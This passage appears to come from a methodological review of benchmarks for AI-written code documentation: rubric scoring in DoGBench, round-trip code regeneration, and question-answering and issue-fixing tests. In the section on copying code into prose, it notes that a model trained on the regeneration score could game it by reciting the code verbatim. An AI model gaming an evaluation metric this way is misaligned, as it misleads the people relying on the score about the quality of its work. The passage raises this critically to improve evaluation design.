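A rubric made from official documentation inherits the documentation's gaps. If a project's pages explained parse_port's default but did not mention the ValueError, the rubric tree would have no leaf for the error, and a wiki that warned about it would earn no extra credit. This is still an improvement on BLEU, which can penalise such additions.

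Errors in the official pages are more harmful. If the pages describe a feature that the developers have removed, a wiki based on the current code will correctly omit it and so fail that leaf. The judges work from the wiki and the rubric, and the paper does not describe them as consulting the code, so they may not notice the error. They may also accept a wiki that covers the right topic but describes it incorrectly.

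The official documentation may also have a different purpose from the wiki. Electron is a tool for building desktop applications, and much of its documentation teaches developers how to use it. A good wiki about Electron's internal architecture could still omit much of that material. Hoang and colleagues attribute the low scores on C and C++ mainly to the difficulty of analysing those languages. But they tested only one repository per language, so differences in the official documentation could also explain the scores.

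Checking the rubric against the code would help with errors and some omissions. An evaluator could remove leaves that the code contradicts and add public functions that the official pages omit.

### Requirements from a code change

In DoGBench, which Liu and colleagues released in September 2026, an AI agent receives a repository as it was before the documentation changed, along with either a code change or a report that something is missing from the documentation. The agent must edit the documentation or decide that no edit is necessary. Of the 292 tasks, 205 need an edit and 87 do not.

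The developers' real edit is available for most of the tasks that need one, but the rubrics do not reward similarity to it. A research agent studies the change and the repository, and can install the software and run examples. Models then draft criteria, compare several candidate edits to find points they missed, and revise the list. A model from another family challenges the revised list. The research agent might find the developers' text online, but every criterion needs evidence independent of it.

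In one of these debates, the two models disagreed about a change that let users supply several inputs at once to Doc Detective, a tool for testing documentation. The first model argued that the documentation should explain what happens to web addresses, partly because most candidate edits did so. The second pointed out that the original request and the tests concerned local files. The first model eventually agreed to treat this explanation as optional.

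Each criterion covers one specific fact or decision. For example, for a change that let one Helm settings file contain several documents, separate criteria could cover whether the text explains that Helm reads the documents in order, that later values override earlier ones, and that Helm merges nested settings. It is much easier to judge these points consistently than to judge whether the text "explains the feature well".

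Generated documentation can differ from what developers wrote and still be acceptable. Developers of the Pants build tool explained how to combine test coverage from several machines by giving a complete GitHub Actions workflow. An agent instead wrote general steps and shell commands. Its version scored 92.3 out of 100, losing marks for omitting a warning about misleading reports.

The developers' own text can also contain errors. In another Pants edit, an extra slash made a documented deployment command unusable. Readers following an edit to OpenCost, a tool for tracking cloud spending, would have stored a password-like secret in one part of a computer cluster and tried to use it from another part that could not access it. These edits scored 50.0 and 44.4. Rewarding similarity to either one would have encouraged the same mistake, though these selected examples do not show how often accepted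 documentation is wrong.

### Calculating a DoGBench score

DoGBench has three types of criterion. A requirement always applies. A conditional criterion applies only if the edit does something specific, such as including a certain type of example. Both are worth one point, with no partial credit. The third type prohibits something, such as an invented command. Avoiding it earns nothing, but including it costs a point:

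score = 100 × (criteria passed − prohibitions broken) / criteria that apply

The average rubric has 16 criteria in all. Prohibitions do not count in the denominator, and the score cannot fall below 0. An edit that meets 12 of 16 applicable requirements and contains one prohibited statement scores 100 × (12 − 1) / 16 = 68.75.

About a quarter of the criteria are critical, meaning that failing one would be enough to send the edit back for revision. Critical failures include misstating important behaviour and leaving out something the reader needs to complete the main task. An edit with any critical failure cannot score more than 60. If any of the four missed requirements or the prohibited statement in the example was critical, the score falls from 68.75 to 60.

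The cap stops an edit from making up for a dangerous mistake with many minor details. However, Liu and colleagues chose 60 as a policy and did not derive it from maintainers' decisions. Even with the cap, an edit that fails a critical requirement can outscore one that meets them all. Suppose four of 16 requirements are critical. An edit that fails one of the four but meets everything else scores 60, while an edit that meets all four but only five of the other twelve scores 56.25. A team that wants to know whether documentation is safe to publish should therefore look at critical failures separately.

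The scoring also favours adding more content, because an edit gains a point for each required fact but usually loses nothing for padding. A model flagged 3.2% of edits when the researchers asked it in general terms to look for empty prose, and 7.6% when they listed specific signs, such as repeated points and excessive bullet lists.

### Credit for leaving documentation alone

Many code changes do not affect users, and documenting them makes useful information harder to find. DoGBench therefore also measures how often an agent correctly makes no edit. The overall score is the harmonic mean of this rate, N, and the average quality of the agent's edits, D:

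overall score = 2 × D × N / (D + N)

An agent scores 0 overall if it edits everything, because its N is 0, or if it never edits, because its D is 0. The table gives results for 117 tasks whose rubrics Liu and colleagues have kept private.

| Model | Overall score | Edit quality (D) | Correctly left alone (N) | Edits with no critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 77.1% | 26.8% |
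| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 48.6% | 39.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.2 | 30.1 | 82.9% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 43.9 | 34.6 | 60.0% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 85.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 30.8 | 57.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 28.6% | 36.6% |

The last column is the share of tasks needing documentation for which the agent produced an edit with no critical failure. Qwen had the best overall score, 47.3, but this is not a percentage of expert quality. GPT-5.5's edits were the second best, but it came last overall because it made unnecessary edits in 25 of 35 cases.

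This weakness would matter even more in practice, where about six in seven routine changes need no documentation. If the benchmark's rates held for 700 such changes, GPT-5.5 would edit the documentation for 96 of the 100 that needed it and for about 430 of the 600 that didn't. Qwen would edit it for about 80 of the 100 and make about 140 unnecessary edits.

The decision to leave documentation alone is harder to score fairly than an edit. For some tasks, the only evidence that no edit was needed is that the developers made none within 90 days. They may have forgotten, in which case an agent that makes the needed edit is marked down. Small differences in the overall score also mean little, because each agent attempted each task only once. On all 292 tasks, Qwen still came first, but GLM 5.2 moved ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

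### Checks against maintainers

Liu and colleagues had project maintainers review 42 of the tasks. The benchmark's automatic decision on whether documentation was needed matched the maintainers' decision in 41 of them.

For 23 tasks that needed an edit, maintainers also wrote their own criteria without seeing the generated ones. The generated rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, but only 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria appeared in the maintainers' lists. Many of the rest were routine checks that reviewers tend to leave unstated, such as following the project's conventions. Others were useful but less important. Every criterion is worth one point, so these extras can affect the score as much as criteria a maintainer would insist on.

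The extra criteria did not drastically change the results. When the researchers scored the same edits with both kinds of rubric, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.755 and put the same edit ahead in 85.0% of pairwise comparisons.

In a separate study, the scoring model's verdicts matched a human reference on 310 of 330 criteria, or 93.9%. One of the paper's authors settled disagreements in that reference after review, so the figure does not measure agreement between two independent people. An error rate of 6.1% means about one wrong verdict per 16 criteria, which would typically move a score by about 6 points. If errors are independent and as common on critical criteria as on others, an edit with four critical criteria has about a 22% chance of at least one wrong verdict on them, which could impose or remove the cap by mistake.

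Maintainers needed 30 to 60 minutes to write each rubric. Writing them for all 205 tasks would take about 100 to 205 hours, or $6,000 to $12,300 at $60 an hour. That is much less than the estimated cost of a gold standard, but the researchers considered it too expensive for their study. They also had only one maintainer per task, and the maintainers' priorities differed. For example, one wanted each page to be self-contained, while another preferred to reveal detail gradually.

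The authors have an interest in the results. Two are affiliated with Promptless, which builds documentation agents and could benefit from evidence that general-purpose agents write poor documentation. Others have ties to Helm, Mautic and PostHog, whose projects are in the benchmark. The authors' expertise helps them write realistic criteria, but an independent group should repeat the checks. The rubrics for 175 tasks are public, so outsiders can examine part of the benchmark.

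### What the agents got wrong

The audit of 1,267 edits behind DoGBench sorted their faults into types, and one edit can have several. The table lists the main types and two rarer ones, with the qualities each affects.

| Fault | Share of edits | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step or decision | 45.5% | completeness |
| False description of a real feature | 36.6% | accuracy |
| Missing core concept or reference detail | 32.5% | completeness |
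| Missing supporting information | 26.5% | completeness |
| Missing prerequisite | 21.0% | completeness |
| Information in a place readers may not find | 20.7% | organisation |
| No explanation of who needs it or why | 19.9% | completeness |
| Related page left out of date | 13.3% | consistency |
| Invented feature, command or guarantee | 6.1% | accuracy |
| Broken link, markup or convention | 0.9% | standardisation |

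Agents rarely broke the rules of form. Most faults in their edits were missing or false content, so a rubric like CodeDoc's, which mostly rewards form, would miss much of what was wrong. The mix of faults may differ for docstrings, which have fewer steps and prerequisites to leave out.

Liu and colleagues also examined records of the agents' work to find the causes. In 36.0% of cases, the agent explained a feature without examining how people use it. In 33.1%, it made a plausible assumption instead of inspecting the decisive evidence. In 30.1%, it stopped looking after finding one suitable page to edit. Better writing instructions alone would not give the agents the evidence they missed.

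### Mistakes that no criterion anticipates

If a criterion states a fact about the code, a judge can check a docstring's accuracy without seeing the code. For example, a judge can decide whether a docstring warns about the ValueError without seeing parse_port, because the evaluator has already established that the error occurs. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) applies this idea to code changes. A model writes the rubric from the requested change and the current code, and is told not to look for the real solution in the project's history. The judge sees only the problem, the proposed change and the criterion, so the criterion must contain the facts the judge needs.

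But nobody can list every false statement in advance. A docstring that meets all four requirements for parse_port could include the unsupported explanation about the company's proxy and still get full marks, because the prohibition covers only a false claim about out-of-range numbers. A broader ban on invented content would help only if the judge could tell that the explanation was invented.

To catch such claims, an evaluator must check what the documentation contains as well as what it should contain. The students who rated CONTRIBUTING files for Zheng and colleagues checked statements against the repository, and an evaluator of the parse_port documentation could do the same. Following the ISO standard's rules for API references, the evaluator would include permitted values and exceptions in the rubric and take the correct answers from the code. They would then check each remaining statement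 separately and flag the claim about the proxy as unsupported.

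## Rebuilding code from its documentation

Unlike a rubric, which checks only the facts someone put in it, the round-trip test needs no list of facts. A language model rebuilds the code from its description, and the original tests then check whether the new code behaves like the old code. If it does, either the description contained what the tests check, or the model supplied it from somewhere else.

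### The round trip step by step

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, proposed the test for code. They took the idea from software testing, where a programmer might check a compression program by confirming that a file survives compression and decompression unchanged. For code, the steps are:

1. A model describes a piece of code in words.
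2. A program removes the code from its file.
3. A model writes the code again from the description.
4. A program puts the new code where the old code was and runs the project's tests.

Models vary their answers, so the evaluator repeats the process and averages the results:

score = rebuilt versions that pass all the tests / rebuilt versions written

Allamanis and colleagues wanted to rank models, so they had each model describe code and then rebuild it from its own description. Across seven models, the scores correlated at 0.96 with a standard measure of how often each model writes correct code from a human-written problem description. This is good evidence that the test measures coding ability, but not that a passing description is good documentation. To compare descriptions, an evaluator has to keep the rebuilding model fixed and change only the text.

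Suppose a model receives the first line of parse_port and one of its three docstrings, and has to write the rest of the function. The table shows the likely results of four tests.

| Test | Human reference | Candidate A (false) | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "80" gives 80 | pass | pass | pass |
| "70000" gives 8080 | pass | fail | pass |
| "0" gives 8080 | uncertain | fail | pass |
| "kumquat" raises a ValueError | probably pass | probably pass | probably pass |

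Code rebuilt from Candidate A raises an error for "70000", so the test catches the false statement without anybody writing a criterion for it. The human reference doesn't give the permitted range. Most models have learned that port numbers stop at 65535, but some might allow 0, which the original code rejects.

None of the docstrings mentions the ValueError, but the omission probably won't cause a test to fail, because the rebuilt code will most likely call int() too and raise the same error. A model might instead write defensive code that catches the error and returns the default. That code would fail the last test, but it would pass all the tests if the developer had never written that one.

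### How much the description contributes

A model can sometimes rebuild code without a description because the surrounding file makes the answer obvious. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the rebuilding step with an empty instruction, "TODO: Implement.", and subtract the resulting score from the score it gets with the description. They call the difference the forward lift.

The lift can distinguish models with similar scores. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, PaLM 2-S* scored 18.3% and Gemini Nano 2 scored 18.9%. The lift was 9.8 points for PaLM 2-S* but 3.7 for Gemini Nano 2, which could do most of its rebuilding without its own descriptions. For the weakest model, PaLM 2-S, the lift was slightly negative.

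Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, apply the same logic to documentation for real projects. Their system, MemDocAgent, uses a single agent to document every function, module and repository in one long session, checking each new text against what it has already written. For their measure of "information sufficiency", they deleted the bodies of 312 functions in 20 Python repositories and kept the first lines. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then each rewrote the functions from different versions of the documentation. The table shows how often the first attempt passed, averaged over the two models.

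| Documentation | Written by Qwen3-Coder | Written by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 20.9% | 33.4% |
| DocAgent | 23.1% | 26.2% |
| RepoAgent | 29.2% | 34.9% |
| MemDocAgent, function description only | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| MemDocAgent, with module and repository descriptions | 46.1% | 46.9% |

The rate was 13.1% with no documentation and 17.5% with the developers' own docstrings. That is a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 33.8 for the best generated documentation. Bae and colleagues explain that developers write short summaries, while the generators write at length. Human docstrings are therefore very easy to beat on this test, though the developers who wrote them were not trying to include enough detail to rewrite the function.

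The test also ranks generators differently from an LLM judge. In the same study, a judge rated DocAgent's documentation well above RepoAgent's for helpfulness (0.56 against 0.39 with Qwen3-Coder), but models rebuilt more functions from RepoAgent's. *Beyond Lexical Similarity* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores a repository's documentation by regenerating its code and running the unit tests. The benchmark's results for popular open-source agents also differ from those of standard measures, both with and without references. These differences show that regeneration measures something the other methods don't, but they don't show that it is a better guide to quality.

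The choice of rebuilding model can also change how documentation methods rank. When GPT-5-mini wrote the documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the text from plain prompting than with RepoAgent's (44.2% against 35.2%), while GPT-4o-mini did better with RepoAgent's (34.5% against 22.6%). A regeneration score therefore depends on both the documentation and the rebuilding model, so an evaluator should use more than one rebuilding model before ranking methods.

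### Eleven files from SymPy

In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog rebuild whole files instead of single functions. Their benchmark has eleven files from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Gemini 3.5 Flash describes each file without seeing its tests. In a separate step, the same model rebuilds the file from the description, the surrounding package and a list of the public names the file must define.

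Fidelity is the share of the original tests that the new file passes, averaged over three runs. Density is the relative length of the description:

density = tokens in the description / tokens in the code

A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text.

| File | Lines of code | Density | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 48 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| point | 1,376 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
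| unitsystem | 205 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| unitsystem_v2 | 205 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| homomorphisms | 549 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| ast | 1,869 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| lambdify | 1,402 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| symbol | 925 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| pycode | 642 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| gamma_matrices | 716 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| rings | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| **Mean** | **946** | **0.69** | **0.32** |

Density and fidelity have a correlation of 0.88. Arman and Molybog conclude that when the model compresses a large file too much, the description loses details that the rebuilder needs.

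### Whether file size explains the correlation

The largest files also had the sparsest descriptions, and large files are harder to rebuild for other reasons. If every 100 lines carried a 10% risk of a mistake that stops the file from loading, a 48-line file would load about 95% of the time and a 2,470-line file about 7% of the time, however good the description.

In the table, the number of lines has a correlation of −0.77 with density and −0.54 with fidelity. Controlling for the number of lines only lowers the correlation between density and fidelity from 0.88 to 0.86, or to 0.72 using the logarithm of the number of lines. The files point and lambdify are almost equal in length, but the description of point was twice as dense, and its fidelity was 0.67 against 0.11 for lambdify. File size alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

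However, eleven files are too few for this kind of adjustment to be conclusive, especially when two of them are versions of the same file. Among the seven files with more than 600 lines, the correlation is 0.72, but it drops to 0.08 without one file, point. The table mostly contrasts a few small files with thorough descriptions and a group of large files with thin ones. A better experiment would describe the *same* file at several densities, which would remove the effect of size.

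### Completeness and length

The correlation of 0.88 between fidelity and relative length can be consistent with the paper's main claim, that completeness determines fidelity and length does not, if relative length reflects how much of the file the description covers. A file with 2,470 lines contains far more names, constants and conditions than one with 48, so a description of a given length leaves out more of them. If all the files have about the same number of tokens per line, the description of `rings` was roughly seven times as long as that of `contains`, for a file 51 times as long. On the same assumption, the *absolute* length of the descriptions had a correlation of only about −0.2 with fidelity.

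Arman and Molybog tested length more directly in a separate task where a model had to return five settings that appeared only in a description. A 38-word description and a 664-word one with the same facts both produced perfect results. In a harder version with 28 similarly named settings, the long description failed every time because it described the settings without giving their exact names. Once the team added the names, the long description worked as well as the short one.

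Padding therefore neither helped nor hurt on this task. The evidence for completeness, however, is weaker than it looks. When a description contained one, three or all five of the facts, the model returned that many, as expected for values it had no other way to learn. Nobody counted the missing facts in the eleven SymPy descriptions, so the benchmark supports the claim only indirectly, through the reasons files failed. These included a missing import, an error message with the wrong wording, and a lost rule, such as one requiring that an object never change.

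### Writing documentation to pass the test

If regeneration measures completeness, a writer can use the score to find out what a description lacks. Arman and Molybog had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrite the instructions given to the describing model, keeping each new version only if it raised this score:

objective = mean fidelity − 0.1 × (mean words / 300)

The length penalty is light enough that a version that raised fidelity by 0.5 would be worth keeping even if it added as many as 1,500 words. Even so, the process first raised fidelity to 1.0 on three training files and then shortened the descriptions without reducing fidelity. On two files it had not used, fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0 while the descriptions became shorter. This suggests that the choice of content matters more than length. It is better evidence for this than the correlation because it compares descriptions of the same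 files, but two files are very few.

The final instructions require the documentation to give every import, the exact value of every constant, and the conditions for every exception and return value. Documentation for parse_port written this way would include the range and the default, and probably the ValueError.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Whack-a-Mole*, revise the documentation itself. Their system, DocSearch, has a model write tests for a Python module and keeps those that the original code passes. It then rebuilds the code from the documentation and uses the error messages from failed tests to correct the text. A correction can break something else, because a function rebuilt from a new description may no longer work with the functions that call it. DocSearch therefore starts with functions that call no others, and rejects any revision that makes another function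 do worse.

GPT-4o correctly rebuilt 90.7% of 227 functions, methods and classes from DocSearch's text, compared with 29.5% from RepoAgent's and 23.3% from DocAgent's. The final score came from held-out tests. But the comparison favours DocSearch, since it was the only one of the three that got feedback on how its text performed and could try again.

### Rebuilding whole libraries

*The Code of Theseus*, by Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, extends the round trip to design documents. A coding agent had to rebuild 29 small Python libraries under two conditions. In one, it received only a statement of the library's purpose. In the other, it also received the requirements and architecture documents that a model had recovered from the original code. The agent could run 30% of the tests while working and was scored on the other 70%.

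The extra documents made little difference to behaviour. The agent passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without them and 35.8% with them, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.8. The agent may have been the limiting factor, because 69% of the runs used all 1,000 steps.

The documents did affect how the agent divided the library into modules. Sas and colleagues compared its modules with the original ones, ignoring any that the instructions had already named. They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's modules that were in the original with the share of the original modules that the agent created. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.63 with the documents. Test results alone would not have shown this difference, so regeneration can reveal something about architecture documents if the evaluator also examines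 the structure of the new code.

This structural score, however, again depends on resemblance to one existing design, and Sas and colleagues acknowledge that many others would be valid. A document could therefore score lower for leading an agent to a better structure.

### Copying the code into prose

The easiest way to get a perfect score is to repeat the code. Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could ignore its instructions, recite the code and then copy it back. They think ordinary models are unlikely to do this, but that training a model on the score would naturally lead to it.

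They limit each description to 128 characters. This keeps out long passages of code, but the body of parse_port has only about 90 characters and would fit. Bae and colleagues forbid source code in MemDocAgent's documentation, but their instructions also ask for a flowchart of each function's branches and loops, which is close to the source code in another notation.

Density is meant to expose copying in the SymPy benchmark, but density does not lower the fidelity score. The only file with perfect fidelity had a description 57% longer than its code, so a reader would have been better off reading the code.

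Rebuilding in a different programming language is a stricter check, since copied Python is not valid Java. Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o either DocSearch's documentation or the Python source and asked for a Java version. It correctly produced 68.7% of the functions and classes from the documentation and 41.4% from the source. In Go, the figures were 62.3% and 39.6%. The documentation evidently contained more than a transcription of the code. But it had also been corrected over many rounds using test results, and the source-only condition had no such correction, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about prose in general.

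### Knowledge the description did not supply

A capable model can make a poor description look complete by filling its gaps from general knowledge, such as the upper limit on port numbers, or from its memory of the original file.

The simplest control is to score the model without any documentation. The forward lift uses this control, as do Bae and colleagues with their 13.1%. It doesn't rule out memorization entirely, because even a vague description may prompt a model to reproduce memorized code when the function's name alone would not.

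Arman and Molybog chose SymPy files from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks that they expect model developers to keep out of their training data. They also looked for word-for-word copies of the original files and found none. The choice of benchmark offers limited protection, since a developer can exclude the benchmark's tasks and still train on one of the many public copies of SymPy. Their related experiment on fixing bugs is more reassuring, because the model passed only 8% of tests on average when it had the bug report but neither the file nor a description.

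Sas and colleagues gave the agent no access to any copy of the libraries and compared two conditions in which it had the same chance to remember them. The comparison should cancel most of the effect of memory, unless the architecture document prompted the agent to recall the original structure. Testing on private code written after the model's training would be a stronger control.

### One bad import

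When a model rebuilds a whole file, a single wrong import or syntax error can stop the file from loading, and then no test can run. This was the main reason for the zeros in the SymPy table, because many other parts of the library import the rebuilt files.

The averages don't show how abrupt this is. For unitsystem_v2, the three runs have a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, one run must have scored about zero and the other two roughly 0.8 to 1. For ast, two of the three runs must have scored about zero. A mean fidelity of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the description covered 61% of the behaviour.

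Arman and Molybog, like Sas and colleagues, give the rebuilder a list of names that the new code must define, which prevents some of these failures. Replacing only a function's body avoids most of them, because the imports and the rest of the file stay in place. Repeated runs also help, as long as the evaluator publishes each result. It would also help to report load failures separately from wrong behavior in files that loaded, because only the wrong behavior helps much in identifying which facts are missing.

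### Behaviour that no test checks

The round trip can be no more thorough than the tests. Bae and colleagues had 564 test cases for 312 functions, an average of fewer than two per function. For most of these functions, a docstring could misdescribe a rare case without lowering its score.

Hidden tests stop an agent from writing code that satisfies only the examples it has seen, but they don't extend coverage, whereas generating more tests does. DocSearch's tests are fairly safe to rely on because the original code has to pass them first, but this also means that any bug in the original counts as correct behaviour.

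More tests would still not check whether a docstring gives the right reasons for a design, because those reasons have no effect on behaviour. A docstring gets the same score whether it correctly explains the default of 8080, invents a reason for it, or gives none.

### Text for rebuilding and text for people

Most people read documentation to use or change the code, not to rebuild it from scratch. Arman and Molybog tested text from OpenWiki, a tool that writes documentation for coding agents. The text described public functions clearly and gave examples of their use, but on three files it scored 0.00, 0.67 and 0.00, against 0.73, 1.00 and 0.85 for Arman and Molybog's own descriptions. Both zeros came from leaving out an internal detail that few callers would need, such as a private helper function that the tests imported.

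Official documentation has the same problem. In *Closing the Loop*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) had an agent rebuild repositories from their official API documentation, and it recovered only about 17% of the original volume of code. Shorter code isn't necessarily worse, but these rebuilds also covered only 74.2% of the original kinds of functionality, compared with 98.5% when the agent used a detailed map of each repository's functions, files and dependencies.

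Some evidence suggests that text written for regeneration can also suit people. Cheng and colleagues asked five people with computing backgrounds to rate 30 pairs of descriptions, without telling them which had been through DocSearch. On a 5-point scale, the revised versions scored 4.43 for helpfulness and 4.42 for clarity, against 2.40 and 2.88 for the originals. The team had selected cases in which the text changed substantially, and the originals were weak, so the result shows that readers like having precise facts added to vague descriptions, but not that they would prefer a specification to a well-written guide.

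A writer who aims only at the regeneration score has no reason to include anything that doesn't help rebuild the code. Arman and Molybog's optimiser produced instructions for the model to "avoid conceptual overviews, design rationale, or code comments." For parse_port, that rules out explaining why bad port numbers produce a default instead of an error, which a maintainer might need to know before changing the function.

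## Answering questions and fixing issues with the documentation

Evaluators can also test documentation by having a person or language model use it to answer a question about the code or fix a bug, then scoring the result. They don't need exemplary human-written documentation for this, but they still need to know the right answers.

Suppose we ask what parse_port does with the text "70000". A reader who has only Candidate A will wrongly answer that it raises an error, while a reader who has only Candidate B will correctly answer 8080. For "kumquat", a reader who has only one of the three docstrings may guess 8080, because none of them mentions the ValueError. But a competent reader who can also see the function will answer both questions correctly with any of the docstrings. The same docstring can therefore look essential or useless, depending on whether the reader has the code.

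### Questions made from code changes

*Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWD-Bench, a set of 4,170 entries for testing the documentation of whole repositories. Each entry comes from a pull request, a change that a developer proposes and the project reviews before accepting. The researchers collected about 177,400 pull requests from 12 well-known Python projects and chose one version of each project to document. They kept reviewed changes in which human developers added features, and checked that earlier additions were still in the chosen version. Claude Sonnet 4 then described what each feature is, why developers wanted it and how it works, without naming any files.

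Each description leads to three tasks for the reader:

- **Detection.** Decide whether the chosen version has the feature. It does in about half of the entries, and in the rest the project added the feature later.
- **Localisation.** List the files that implement the feature, two on average.
- **Completion.** Fill in technical details that the researchers have blanked out of the description. An average entry has seven or eight blanks.

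One entry is about a feature from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of how a project's packages depend on each other. Python programmers sometimes put an import in a block marked TYPE_CHECKING, which only type-checking tools use. The feature identifies these imports and marks them in the diagram with a separate kind of link, TYPE_DEPENDENCY. Its code is spread over three files, so a description of any one function is unlikely to explain the whole feature.

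The completion task for this entry had four blanks. The reading model filled all four correctly with documentation from RepoAgent and none with documentation from plain prompting. RepoAgent gives its writing model context about how each piece of code connects to the rest of the repository, which plain prompting lacks. RepoAgent's descriptions mentioned both TYPE_CHECKING and TYPE_DEPENDENCY. Yet an LLM judge gave both texts 5 out of 5 on qualities such as completeness and usefulness.

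The judge had no knowledge of the repository, so it could not detect what the second text left out. The case shows that a judge can give a perfect mark to documentation that fails its reader completely, but it doesn't show how often judges make this mistake, because Wang and colleagues chose it to illustrate the problem.

### SWD-Bench scores

To limit costs, the researchers used a random sample of 480 entries, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as readers. A search program split the documentation into passages and gave the models only those most similar to the question, up to a limit of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The table shows Gemini's results with the highest limit. Detection is the average of the success rates for features that exist and features that don't, so guessing scores about 50%. Localisation is an F1 score for the list of files, and completion is the share of blanks filled with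 exactly the right words.

| Documentation | Detection | Localisation | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 31.6% | 19.7% |
| Human-written | 63.0% | 68.2% | 28.1% |
| Plain prompting | 60.9% | 63.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepWiki | 56.1% | 57.3% | 26.4% |
| AutoDoc | 60.8% | 64.7% | 27.1% |
| DocAgent | 63.1% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| RepoAgent | 69.5% | 71.1% | 30.1% |
| RepoAgent and source code | 76.3% | 80.4% | 31.3% |

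Every kind of documentation helped, and RepoAgent's helped most. The developers' own docstrings, comments and guides did about as well as DocAgent's text. Human-written documentation was much more useful here than in the rebuilding experiment by Bae and colleagues, where docstrings helped little. This may be because these questions don't require every detail of a function. RepoAgent also beat DocAgent in both earlier comparisons based on rebuilding code, which is a quite different test of usefulness, although the LLM judge in one of them preferred DocAgent.

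The comparison between human and generated text may favor the generated text, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the questions and the documentation for every generator except DeepWiki. If the model tends to describe a feature in the same words each time, the search program will find its passages more easily and the reader will match more of the missing words. Writing the questions with a different model would show how much this affects the comparison.

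Localisation scores may also depend on how the documentation is organised. The search program labels each passage with the path of its documentation file. Tools that document one function at a time may arrange their output by source file, in which case the label gives the reader a strong hint about the location. This could explain why plain prompting doubled the localisation score even though its text in the pylint case was uninformative.

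Completion gives no credit for a correct answer in different words. Accepting answers that are at least 80% similar in spelling raises RepoAgent's score only from 30.1% to 33.9%, but a paraphrase would usually fail this looser test too.

The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the rest. In that row, source code replaced half of RepoAgent's documentation within the same 4,096-token limit, and the scores still went up. Wang and colleagues report no scores for source code alone, so their results show that documentation is better than nothing, but not that it helps a reader who can search the code.

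### Adding documentation to the code

*Code-QA-Bench* includes the missing comparison, testing four models on questions about ten Python repositories under three conditions. In the first, the models had no access to the repository and relied on memory. In the second, they could search the code, but the researchers had deleted all docstrings, comments and documentation files. In the third, they had the complete repository. GPT-5.4 scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the table gives the average on a scale from 0 to 1.

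| Questions | No repository | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 based on documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

For the first group of questions, the code raised the average score by 0.231 and the documentation added another 0.071. The second figure understates the benefit because models that could search the code already nearly always got full marks for specificity by naming files and functions. Averaging only accuracy and completeness raises the gain from documentation to about 0.107. All four models improved more on completeness than on accuracy, which suggests that the documentation mainly supplied details they would otherwise have left out.

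Part of the gain comes from the test's design, because a model wrote the correct answers to these 100 questions from the documentation alone. Any false statement in the documentation therefore counts as true. The questions are also weak evidence of how often developers need information that the code can't provide.

The tiny difference in the second row is also partly by design, because another model had removed from the correct answers any claims that depended on documentation. Documentation could still have helped the models avoid mistakes or find the right code, but it hardly did. The only significant gain among the four types of question was 0.011, for questions about where something is in the repository. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower with documentation (0.755) than without it (0.772). The paper suggests that the model used some of its limited turns to read irrelevant pages.

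No human has validated the questions and answers, and a single model marked everything. A model that scores 0.629 from memory, without a repository, is also not a good substitute for a newcomer to the project.

### Two results on fixing issues

Answering questions is only a step towards changing the code. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether documentation helps an agent resolve real issues, which are bug reports and feature requests that developers had already dealt with. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, by Arman and Molybog, did the same. In both studies, the agent succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. The table includes the largest of Arman and Molybog's five comparisons in which the agent could see the code, and their separate experiment in which it couldn't.

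| | Wang and colleagues | Arman and Molybog, code present | Arman and Molybog, code withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 57 issues | 58 issues | 11 SymPy files, 3 attempts each |
| Agent | SWE-agent | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Documentation | up to 4,096 tokens, retrieved from the whole repository's documentation | about 80 words on the target file | description of the target file |
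| Result without it | 25 issues resolved (43.86%) | 33 issues resolved (56.9%) | 0.08 of tests passed |
| Result with it | 30 issues resolved (52.63%) | 29 issues resolved (50.0%) | 0.71 of tests passed |

Wang and colleagues describe their result as a 20% improvement, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to five more resolved issues, too few to rule out chance. An exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.06 if the documentation helped with five issues and caused no failures, or 0.23 if it helped with eight and caused three failures. The other generators' documentation led to 27 or 28 resolved issues. The order of the four generators was consistent with their order on the questions, but only three issues separated the first from the last.

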